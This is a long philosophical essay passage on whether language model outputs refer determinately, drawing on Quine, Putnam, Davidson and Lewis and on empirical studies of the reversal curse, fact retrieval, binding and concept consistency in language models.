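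Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to decide between practices that share a name. He mentions one option, Eliot Michaelson's futurism, which holds that later events can help determine what an earlier word referred to. If a model's caption goes on to describe the bat flapping its wings, then "bat" referred to an animal all along. This suits a system that produces text from left to right and may settle on a sense only after it has output the ambiguous word. But later events can't help determine what "bat" referred to if the caption ends with "window" and nobody follows up.

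Grindrod's other theory comes from Ruth Millikan and doesn't require the speaker to be in any particular mental state. On this theory, words stay in use because they benefit both speakers and hearers, and a word's function is the effect that keeps it in use. A declarative sentence's function is to give the hearer a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, somewhat as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular sentence has this function because of the earlier uses it derives from, even if it convinces no one. The ants' trail has no function because the usefulness of the words doesn't help explain the trail's shape. According to Grindrod, the usefulness of words does help explain a language model's output, because pre-training picks up on the factors that led people to use each word where they did. A program that chose each word by looking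 only at the previous one would be too crude to capture those factors.

On this theory, the two words spelled "bat" have separate ancestries and separate functions. If a model outputs "bat" because of patterns learned from people writing about animals, the output belongs to the animal word and its meaning is determinate. If both ancestries contributed about equally to the token's probability, nothing in the theory assigns the output to one word rather than the other, so it is indeterminate whether the caption is about an animal or a piece of equipment.

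## Can evidence single out one interpretation of what a model says?

A dictionary lists the possible meanings of "bat", and a little more text usually shows which one a caption uses. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine described a harder case, in which rival interpretations fit everything an interpreter could observe. A linguist is studying a language that nobody has ever translated. A speaker points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine asked what justifies that translation.

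### Rabbits, stages and parts

*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) quotes the passage in which Quine proposed two alternative readings of "gavagai". The word might apply to stages of rabbits, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a stage of it and parts of it, so a speaker whom the linguist asks "Gavagai?" will say yes on the same occasions whichever reading is right.

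The readings differ over what counts as one object. When a rabbit sits in the grass for a minute, there is one gavagai on the ordinary reading, a series of them on the stage reading, and many at once on the part reading. Someone who points to the rabbit's ear and then its foot has pointed to the same rabbit but different parts, and someone who sees it in the morning and again in the evening has seen the same rabbit but different stages.

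To ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", the linguist would first have to know which expression in the language means "same". An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, points out that the sentence she translates as this question might equally mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" The speaker would answer yes in the evening on either translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought that reference requires being able to re-identify an object over time. A child who says "Fido" whenever the dog appears may only be responding to the sight of it. So the linguist can't settle what "gavagai" refers to without also settling the words for sameness, and she can translate those to suit any of the three readings.

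Observing more uses of a word rules out many wrong guesses about its meaning, but not guesses such as "rabbit stage" for "rabbit". Blythe and his co-authors model an ideal learner who keeps only the meanings that have fitted every use of a word so far. If a wrong meaning fits each occasion with probability p, independently of the others, it survives t occasions with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.9, its chance of surviving fifty occasions is about half of one per cent. "Rabbit stage" fits whenever "rabbit" does, so p = 1 and it always survives. Blythe and colleagues show that a learner can succeed even with infinitely many candidate meanings, given at least a very weak way of ranking them by plausibility. But they accept that repetition can't separate meanings that always apply together. The learner therefore has to find rabbits more plausible than rabbit stages from the start.

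In a passage quoted in the blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine agreed that linguists follow a working rule that a short expression probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against its background. But he denied that the rule had any objective basis.

Evidence from elsewhere in a language can sometimes help decide between interpretations. In Japanese, a phrase for counting animals contains a number word, a classifier and a noun, rather like "five head of cattle". Quine thought the noun could be read either as already standing for individual animals or as an uncountable noun that the classifier makes countable. Abbott and Hauser (1995) reply in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* that the rest of Japanese grammar shows that the classifier belongs with the number word. If the meaning of a phrase depends on how its parts combine, this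 decides between the two readings. Nobody has found a comparable grammatical clue that would show, in every language, whether a word refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits.

### Words and whole sentences

Quine drew two conclusions about translation. The first, the inscrutability of reference, is that nothing settles what individual words stand for, even when the conditions under which each sentence is true are settled. The second, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two equally good translation manuals could translate the same whole sentence into English sentences that are not equivalent. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, treats the two terms as names for the same problem, but the conclusions have different consequences for judging a model's output.

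The gavagai case is about what a word refers to. The sentence "Gavagai!" is true when a rabbit is present, whether the word stands for rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts. Locke's question about the prince and the cobbler shows what indeterminacy in a whole sentence would be like, because the answer depends on what "same person" means.

Two English sentences can be true in the same situations even though their verbs mean different things. Abbott and Hauser give the example of "The woman sold a car to the man" and "The man bought a car from the woman". Knowing when one of these sentences is true isn't enough to tell us whether its verb stands for buying or selling, but we can distinguish the verbs by looking at other sentences that contain them. Someone who thinks reference is inscrutable has to claim that no number of further sentences would be enough to settle what a word refers to.

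### Swapping Madrid and Paris

Hilary Putnam supported this claim with a simple piece of mathematics. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, explains it by imagining that we lay out everything in the world with labels attached, then shuffle the things while leaving the labels where they are. Suppose the world contains only Madrid, Paris, Spain and France. We can swap the two cities as follows:

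| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Madrid |
| "Spain" | Spain | Spain |
| "France" | France | France |
| "capital of" | Madrid to Spain, Paris to France | Paris to Spain, Madrid to France |

The last row gives the extension of "capital of", meaning the pairs of things it applies to. On the swapped interpretation, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is about Paris and Spain, and it is still true because that pair is now in the extension. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is about Madrid and Spain, and it is still false because that pair is no longer in the extension.

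Nothing depends on the choice of these two sentences. If π is the swap, a and b are any two of the four things, and R is the extension of an expression such as "capital of", then

⟨π(a), π(b)⟩ is in π(R) exactly when ⟨a, b⟩ is in R

where π(R) is the set of pairs we get by applying the swap to every pair in R. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Something is the capital of France" also stays true, since the same four things are available and one of them still fits. There are 24 ways of assigning four names to four things, and each of them has a matching extension for "capital of" that preserves all the truth values.

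We can't tell the interpretations apart by asking what would be true if the world were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes Putnam's argument for this. He defined artificial properties, being a cat* and being a mat*, so that "A cat* is on a mat*" has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible situation, although the cats* in the actual world are cherries. We can do the same for Madrid and Paris by applying the swap in each possible situation separately.

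The swap doesn't affect which of a model's outputs are true or false. If a chatbot outputs "Paris is the capital of Spain", readers using either interpretation will mark it false and disagree only about which city the chatbot was wrong about. Unlike inscrutable reference, indeterminacy in whole sentences would affect these verdicts, because some outputs would be true on one acceptable interpretation and false on another.

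### Causes, charity and naturalness

One objection to swapping Paris for Madrid is that Paris had nothing to do with how people came to use the name "Madrid". Button states this as a general constraint that a correct interpretation must respect the appropriate causal connections between words and things. The constraint rules out the swap for people. It also rules it out for models if their words inherit reference from the people who wrote the training text.

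But if numbers exist, they don't cause anything, so causal history can't exclude an interpretation that keeps the referents of city names the same but swaps which numbers the numerals refer to. Button adds that it is notoriously hard to say which causal connections are appropriate. Maps and newspapers help cause people's uses of "Madrid", but the name doesn't refer to them. Causal history also fails to separate rabbits from rabbit stages, just as it failed to separate H₂O from oxygen.

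In 1973 Donald Davidson introduced the term radical interpretation for working out from scratch what someone means and believes. The two are hard to separate, because we need to know what someone believes to tell what their sentences mean, and we learn most of what they believe from their sentences. As Denson describes Davidson's approach in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. She then follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. This lets her match each sentence with a condition that holds when the speaker accepts it. Where a match would be strained, she can attribute a mistake instead, as long as she can explain how the speaker came to make it.

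Charity rules out careless reinterpretations, such as swapping the names but leaving "capital of" alone, which would make a model that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" wrong about both capitals. But the complete swap makes the same sentences true as the usual interpretation, so it is equally charitable. Davidson knew this, and Button lists him among the philosophers who have used permutation arguments.

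Charity would also excuse too many errors if truth were all that mattered. Suppose a model consistently outputs "Paris is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is the capital of France". Both sentences are true if "Paris" names Madrid and "Madrid" names Paris. According to the Completeness Theorem, a theorem of logic that Button cites, any consistent set of sentences that we can list has an interpretation that is only about the natural numbers and makes them all true. An interpreter who cared only about truth could therefore read any consistent body of output as true statements about numbers. She needs some other constraint to be able to count any of it as mistaken.

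David Lewis looked to the world for a constraint that would single out one interpretation. Abbott and Hauser quote his view that most classes of things are "miscellaneous, gerrymandered, ill-demarcated" and that only an elite minority are eligible for words to refer to. On the swapped interpretation, "capital of" stands for a relation that Paris has to Spain and Madrid has to France. We can describe this relation only by mentioning the swap, so it is much less eligible than the ordinary one. Lewis's constraint also seems to favour taking "rabbit" to refer to rabbits rather than to stages of rabbits, because a rabbit differs in nature from the grass around it, while one stage of a rabbit doesn't differ in nature from the next.

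Naturalness can rule out wrong interpretations only if a language has enough expressions. Suppose we swap Spain and France as well as Madrid and Paris. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is then about Paris and France, but "capital of" keeps its usual extension, so no relation has become less natural. To rule out this double swap, we need an expression that is true of only one of the cities, such as "hosted the 2024 Olympics". A model's outputs contain thousands of such expressions, and few reinterpretations could give all of them natural extensions. However, Lewis treated eligibility as a matter of degree and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain.

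Together, the three constraints exclude many more readings than any one does alone. Causal history ties the names to the right cities, charity requires the interpreter to adjust the meanings assigned to words together, and naturalness counts against artificial relations and perhaps against rabbit stages. The constraints probably don't leave exactly one reading, but they don't have to if the remaining readings differ only trivially.

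### Is a constraint only more theory?

Putnam had a general reply to such proposals. If someone adds a causal theory of reference to the sentences we are trying to interpret, this "is just adding more theory", as Abbott and Hauser quote him. The new sentences need an interpretation too, and we can reinterpret them along with the rest.

For example, we can add the name "Madrid" to our small world as a fifth thing, together with the sentence "Madrid is the source of the name 'Madrid'." On the swapped interpretation, the first "Madrid" in this sentence stands for Paris. The sentence stays true if we let "is the source of" apply to Paris and the name. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism* makes the same point about Putnam's argument: causality, which was supposed to fix what words refer to, becomes just another relation.

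Michael Devitt and Lewis answered that an interpretation can make the description of a constraint true without satisfying the constraint itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a hotel admits only guests with passports, a guest who uses "passport" to mean his library card can truly say "I have a passport," but the hotel will still turn him away. Likewise, the causal constraint requires a connection between the name "Madrid" and the city. Changing what "is the source of" applies to doesn't make Paris the source of that name.

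This answer defeats Putnam's reply, because if causes fix what a word refers to, they do so whether or not anyone has a theory about it. The answer doesn't show that causes do fix reference, and a sceptic can still ask what makes our word "cause" stand for causation. But that question applies to every word anyone uses, so it gives no special reason to doubt a chatbot's words. According to Button, Putnam used the argument to discredit a kind of realism that he thought implied that our words lack definite reference. Putnam didn't conclude that they actually lack it.

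### Are models harder to interpret than people?

Models are in some ways easier to interpret than human speakers. An interpreter can return a model to the same state as often as she likes and give it the same prompt, or a prompt with one word changed. If she always takes the most probable token, any differences between the responses are not due to chance. A human speaker remembers the last question, gets tired and may start to wonder what the linguist is after. The model's interpreter can also collect thousands of responses to situations that Quine's linguist could only have guessed about. She may also have evidence beyond behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter has only behaviour, with Lewis, whose interpreter can also use internal mechanisms.

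Testing a model with more prompts helps us choose between two readings of what it says when those readings lead us to expect different outputs for some prompt. For example, it can show whether "bat" in a particular exchange means the animal or the sports equipment. But no series of prompts can separate two readings that always lead us to expect the same outputs.

A text-only model is harder to interpret than a human speaker in one way, because it shares no surroundings with its interpreter. Davidson's method starts from sentences that a speaker accepts in circumstances the interpreter can also observe, but only the prompt reaches a text-only model. The interpreter can type "A small animal with long ears is eating my lettuce" and get the output "rabbit", but this only connects a word with other words, because she can never watch a rabbit itself prompt the output. If she applies the swap of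 Madrid and Paris to her own prompts as well as to the model's replies, the whole exchange still fits. To rule out the swapped interpretation, she has to take her own words in their usual sense and assume that the model's words are the same words. The history of those words may justify this, but the exchange alone doesn't.

Image input provides some of what is missing, because the interpreter can show a model photographs of the two cities and see which one prompts "Madrid". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes models that combine text and images as a first step towards the way people connect words with things. One of its examples is Imagen, which generates pictures from text. Imagen learns to match visual information to text representations from a language model that stays unchanged during training. But a photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of a rabbit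 stage and of several rabbit parts. Image input also adds a rival interpretation, since a model that outputs "rabbit" for photographs of rabbits might be classifying the photographs by how they look. Video would let the interpreter test whether a model treats an animal that goes behind a bush and comes out again as the same animal.

Tools let a model's output change things outside the conversation. If a chatbot books a ticket to Madrid, the traveller arrives in Madrid. The interpreter can then trace a connection from the word to the city, in addition to the one from the city to the word through the training text. People have supplied part of this new connection, since it depends on a program that pairs the string "Madrid" with a particular station. Actions can also give evidence about what a system counts as one thing. If a robot told to fetch three boxes brings three boxes, rather than one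 box with several sides, it is counting boxes in the ordinary way. Quine could still translate the instruction as being about box sides, but he would have to explain why such a command always produces whole boxes.

Rane and colleagues argue that we should demand stronger proof that a machine shares our concepts than that another person does, because other people have bodies like ours and have had many of the same experiences. This is a reasonable rule about evidence, since we already have good grounds for expecting a stranger to mean roughly what we do by "apple". We start with less reason to assume that we know what the word means in a machine's output, but it doesn't follow that its meaning there is less definite.

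### Wolves and snow

Further tests did decide between two readings of an image classifier's output. Rane and colleagues and Demichelis both discuss this example, which comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and co-authors. All the wolves in the classifier's training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier learned to output "wolf" for snowy backgrounds. On photographs like these, "there is a wolf here" and "there is snow here" fit its output equally well.

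Demichelis describes LIME, a technique that Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced. It estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output by checking what happens when that part is present or absent. For a classifier that tells wolves from huskies, LIME shows which pixels in a photograph counted towards "wolf" rather than "husky", and here the important ones were in the snow. An interpreter could also directly compare the classifier's outputs for a wolf on grass and a husky in snow.

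Demichelis concludes that the classifier faces the inscrutability of reference, as Quine's linguist does. But wolves and snow are easy to separate, because a wolf can stand on grass, whereas no rabbit can appear without a rabbit stage. The original photographs didn't settle whether the output tracked wolves or snow, but better evidence did. Many doubts about what a model's words track are probably of this kind, so an interpreter should look for evidence that separates the possible meanings before she calls a meaning indeterminate.

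The tests don't show that "wolf" meant snow. If it did, the classifier would have been right about every husky in the snow, and its developers would have had nothing to correct. They had chosen the label to mean wolves and judged the output by that meaning. What a system's output tracks is evidence of what the output means, but an output can track something other than what it means.

### Could a model divide the world differently?

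The rival readings so far all use concepts that people already have. A model might instead divide up the world in a way that no human language does. Philosophers call a way of dividing up the world a conceptual scheme.

Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a completely different scheme makes no sense. According to Denson, he identified schemes with languages, and held that languages express the same scheme if we can translate between them. A completely different scheme would therefore need a language we couldn't translate at all. But if we could translate nothing a creature produced, we would have no reason to think it was using a language. We would need a test for language that didn't depend on translation, and Davidson saw no prospect of one.

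He treated partial failures of translation differently. If we understand most of what someone says, we can use that understanding to locate where we differ. Even then, we may be unable to tell whether we differ in our concepts or our beliefs. Rane and colleagues mention young children who see equal amounts of liquid poured into two glasses and say that the tall, thin one contains more. These children may use "more" to mean "higher", or they may mean what we mean and be wrong about the amount. An adult can explain both possibilities in English.

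In 2025, the media theorist Denson used Davidson's argument to respond to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi. Fazi had argued the year before that a language model, which has no senses, builds a world of its own rather than referring to ours. Denson replied that we can recognise a mistake in a model's output only if we take most of the output to be about the same objects we talk about. Stone and Stojnić made much the same point about Amanda Guinzburg's complaint against ChatGPT. Denson also denied that a model's vectors are a second language we have failed to translate. Vectors produce sentences, as electrical and chemical activity in a brain does, and nobody expects to translate brain activity into English.

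Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, responds that the mistake exists only from the human reader's point of view. In her view, people and models exchange tokens but don't share an ontology, or stock of objects. For the model, an output is true insofar as it coheres with the model's own representations. She therefore distinguishes the machines' world, the human world, and a shared world that people and machines could construct, as we might with visitors from another planet. She also rejects the charge of relativism. Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, came to think that theories lack a common measure only in certain groups of related terms, so people can still compare them.

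Denson has identified an assumption that readers need in order to find errors, but it might still be false, so he hasn't shown that a model's outputs are about our objects. Fazi has a harder problem, because she needs to say what the model's world contains. She describes it as a sum of word vectors and the relations among them. The model uses these to produce sentences, but it doesn't follow that the sentences are about them. Coherence doesn't pick out one world either, because by the Completeness Theorem any consistent set of sentences is true of some arrangement of numbers, and also of many other things.

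The wolf classifier divided photographs differently from its developers, but once they found the difference, they could describe it in plain English. A large model may contain distinctions that are much harder to describe. Any description of them, even a very long one, would be a translation. If we can't describe them at all, we can't tell whether the model has divided the world differently or has drawn no distinction between things in the world.

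## Do models keep objects and concepts apart consistently?

An interpreter can't show a text-only model the same object twice, but she can test whether it uses names and concept words consistently. If a name in its output refers to a particular person, what the model gets right about her in one answer should usually be reflected in its other answers about her. If a word expresses a particular concept, the model should apply it to roughly the same things on different occasions. Researchers have tested both, and the results depend a good deal on the test and on how recent the model is.

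### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman to travel to space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models that learn "A is B" in training often can't get from B to A.

To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on short sentences about them. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, thirty always with the description first, and another thirty in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in thirty paraphrases. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model got 96.7 per cent right if it had to supply a name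 and 50 per cent if it had to supply a description, which is harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, it got at most 0.1 per cent right, and it did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the same set.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they reversed these pairs and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked who her son was. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals.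 But Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The failure disappears when "A is B" is in the prompt. GPT-4 then easily infers "B is A", so it can treat the two sentences as being about one person. The failure comes from what the model stores during training. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on "A is B", the update may add information about B to the model's representation of A, because that helps to predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would not help with that prediction.

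### What became of the reversal curse

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a theorem that fits the results for the invented celebrities. One part of a matrix in the model handles forward questions and another part handles reverse questions. Under the theorem's assumptions, training on forward facts alone fills in the first part and leaves the second at zero. For a description b whose correct name is a*, this gives

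score(a* | b) − score(a | b) = 0 for every other name a

so the model has no preference at all for the right answer.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order, not to a failure to grasp that "composed" and "was composed by" express the same relation from opposite ends. Its experiments used controlled training on a network of facts to separate word order from the meaning of the inverse relation. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

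Ordinary training text doesn't state every fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because people write often about only a few things. To address this, they trained on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

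A reversal test also has to use a valid inference. "Madrid is in Spain" does not imply "Spain is in Madrid". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping only the two terms may test whether a model makes invalid reversals. The correct reversal also uses the inverse relation, as in "Spain contains Madrid".

Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two of them. BERT-Large filled gaps in the sentences, as BERT normally does. Gemma-3 4B, a small left-to-right model from Google, was trained on a copy of each sentence with a gap in it, followed by the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large then answered 86.4 per cent of the reverse questions and Gemma 45 per cent, while ordinary next-token training left accuracy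 near zero. Both methods worked only because the gap sometimes fell on the name that the reverse question asks for. When it never did, accuracy dropped to zero.

They also looked at whether the trained models stored each fact once or twice. They compared the vectors from which a model predicted the missing item in each direction, and found that the vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Given the step from one fact's vector to another's, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first, though which other facts it confused with the reverse depended on the training method. They conclude that the models had learned two separate entries for each fact rather than one concept that served both directions, but they don't rule out a more complex link between the entries.

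The two vectors might differ anyway, because one has to lead to a film and the other to a director. Even if the models store the fact twice, they don't necessarily have two concepts of the director. Many people learn "seven eights are fifty-six" and "fifty-six divided by seven is eight" separately at school without forming two concepts of seven.

### Failing to retrieve a fact

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, still do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but the gap is much smaller than it was. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested these and eleven other models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without step-by-step reasoning, and counting only facts that the model had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the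 reverse ones correctly. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

The study separates storing a fact from being able to produce it on request. For each question q, a model gave eight answers, and its grade g(q) was the share of the answers marked correct or incorrect that were correct. The two definitions are:

- a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears;
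- a model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of a set of questions without the passage, two in each direction and in different wordings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to directly recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, and even with reasoning they missed 11 to 12 per cent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those.

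Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who can't think of an acquaintance's name hasn't confused her with anyone else, and will probably recognise the name on hearing it. Similarly, when the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models, and were easier for nine of them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but sometimes can't recall it.

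The multiple-choice results don't quite show this. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall the club from the band, which is the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches the question. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, by putting candidate names into the text. So the models may still lack a stored association from the Boardwalk to Oasis. But they can connect the two when both names are in the text, which a model could not do reliably without a stable way of picking out Oasis.

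A model's failure to retrieve a fact is therefore poor evidence that it has lost track of an object. It would be better evidence if the model had all the relevant facts in its prompt and still treated one person as two, or two people as one.

### Who has which property

Suppose a prompt says that Sita is a nurse who lives in Delhi and Maya is a pilot who lives in Lima. To answer questions about them, a model has to connect each job and city with the right woman, which researchers call binding. Binding tasks test individuation more directly than recall tasks do, because the prompt supplies all the facts and the model only has to keep track of which woman each fact describes.

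Millière and Buckner cite Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that on specific binding tasks language models attach a kind of shared numerical tag to an entity and its attributes. How these tags relate to the variables of a symbolic program is a question about the model's internal vectors more than its behaviour. As behavioural evidence, Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfectly accurate on artificial tests that put a familiar word in a new grammatical role, such as using a noun as an object when the model had seen it only as a subject. To succeed, the model has to treat the word as the same item in both roles.

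When a model gets a binding wrong, the pattern of its answers affects how we should interpret it. Suppose Maya is a pilot in Lima and Sita is a nurse in Delhi. If the model gets both women's cities and jobs wrong, giving each woman the other's, an interpreter could suppose that it uses the two names the other way round, as in the swap of Madrid and Paris, which would make all four answers true. If it gets both jobs right and both cities wrong, exchanging the names won't make all the answers true. The interpreter then has good reason to say that the model keeps the two women apart but has mixed up their cities. The mistake counts as a mix-up of cities only because the model gets enough else right to show which woman is which.

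### Two names for one thing

Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, so if Twain was born in Missouri, Clemens was too. But suppose Mary has read *Huckleberry Finn* and has never heard its author's real name. "Mary believes that Mark Twain wrote novels" is true, while "Mary believes that Samuel Clemens wrote novels" seems false. Philosophers call a context referentially opaque when swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. To handle such sentences, a model has to treat Twain and Clemens as one man when the question is about him, and keep the two names apart when the question is about what Mary believes.

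Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, treat opacity as a special case of a more general difficulty, which is that an expression's value can change with its context. They call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Arithmetic is strongly transparent, since "2 + 3" has the value five wherever it appears. Opacity is one reason English is not strongly transparent.

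They first trained models on an artificial language of logical formulas. The training text joined pairs of formulas with the same truth value, such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

where T is true, F is false, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Afterwards, a simple classifier that used the vectors of a model built like GPT-2 could tell with 98.8 per cent accuracy whether two new formulas had the same value. Wu and colleagues then changed only one feature of the language, so that the surroundings of a symbol could invert its value. Accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. A model built like RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 95.4 per cent to chance when they asked it for the value of a single formula.

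Wu and colleagues found little sign that the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT represented opacity in English, whether they trained a classifier on the models' vectors or compared the vectors for whole sentences. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because later models predict text far better than these two. A chatbot could also answer questions about Mary correctly without encoding the distinction in a form that such methods detect. The human standard is unsettled too, since some philosophers hold that Mary does believe that Clemens wrote novels, and that the second sentence merely sounds wrong because it uses a name she wouldn't recognise.

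### Defining a concept and using it

A model that keeps people and cities apart might still lack a consistent grasp of general concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked, the model clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked about the word, indicated that it didn't rhyme.

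They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function

f : X → {0, 1}

where X contains all the strings relevant to the concept, such as possible haikus, and f assigns 1 to those that count as valid. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. That is why a short exam can test a person's understanding. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having f*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its own interpretation differs from f*.

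Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, all from 2024 or early 2025. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still got 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means random guessing. Random guesses would be wrong half the time, so the models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

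These rates are high, but some of the failures may not be failures of understanding. A person can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write one that doesn't scan. Mancoridis and colleagues assume in their framework that anyone who passes the keystone can also use the concept, which is plausible for recognising a haiku but less so for composing one. Rhymes and syllables are especially hard for a system that receives tokens rather than sounds. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The psychological examples also came from forty posts on a Reddit forum. Behavioural scientists labelled them, but reasonable judges could disagree about whether a stranger's post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

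Mistakes in recognising examples are harder to excuse, because the model only has to answer yes or no. Training in step-by-step reasoning helped little. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, had the lowest failure rate for recognition (0.47) but tied for the highest for editing (0.52). Developers have since replaced the models tested, so we can't infer from these figures how often a model of late 2026 would define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

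The definition of potemkin understanding assumes that a model has a single, incorrect interpretation f. If a model always counted "home" and "stone" as a perfect rhyme, and treated similar pairs alike, an interpreter could say that the model uses "rhyme" for a looser concept than ours. But Mancoridis and colleagues report that the failures also reflect incoherence within the models. A model that accepts an example in one answer and rejects it in another has no single f. The interpreter must then say either that the model has the ordinary concept and sometimes misapplies it, or that it has no definite concept of rhyme.

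She could also compare how people and models group things. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how each trades detail for simplicity. For example, a person who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The study measures how efficiently a model's vectors compress such information and how much meaning they preserve, and it presents these measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human concepts. Comparing groupings bears less directly on stability than repeated questions do, because a model that groups Labradors with poodles, as people do, may still call the same Labrador something else in the next conversation.

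### The same question in other words

If a model has a stable concept, it shouldn't matter much how we word a question about it. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more natural. They ran 104 statistical comparisons across thirteen models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant effect of wording.

This is a good result for the models, but it concerns overall performance. A model could get one fact right only in the first wording and another only in the second, and the two totals would still match. Both wordings were also short, clear questions. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to a task's phrasing or structure can make a model's performance collapse, so they doubt that success on a benchmark always reflects real competence. The two findings are compatible because most of those tasks ask for more than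 a single fact.

Translating the question would be a stricter test, because "What is the capital of Spain?" and "¿Cuál es la capital de España?" share almost no words. But matching answers wouldn't prove that the model uses one concept for both, since it could have learned that Madrid is the capital separately from English and Spanish texts. A better test would train a model on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, only in English and then ask about them in Spanish. If the model could answer questions about Barrington, it would have carried what it learned about her from English to Spanish. If it couldn't, the cause might again be a failure to retrieve the fact.

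### How much stability interpretation needs

Perfect consistency can't be the standard, because no person would meet it. People say the alphabet more slowly backwards, for example. Berglund and colleagues cite studies in which people found it harder to recall lists in reverse order, but know of no human case as stark as GPT-3's near-zero score. An adult who has just learned who directed a film can say what that director made.

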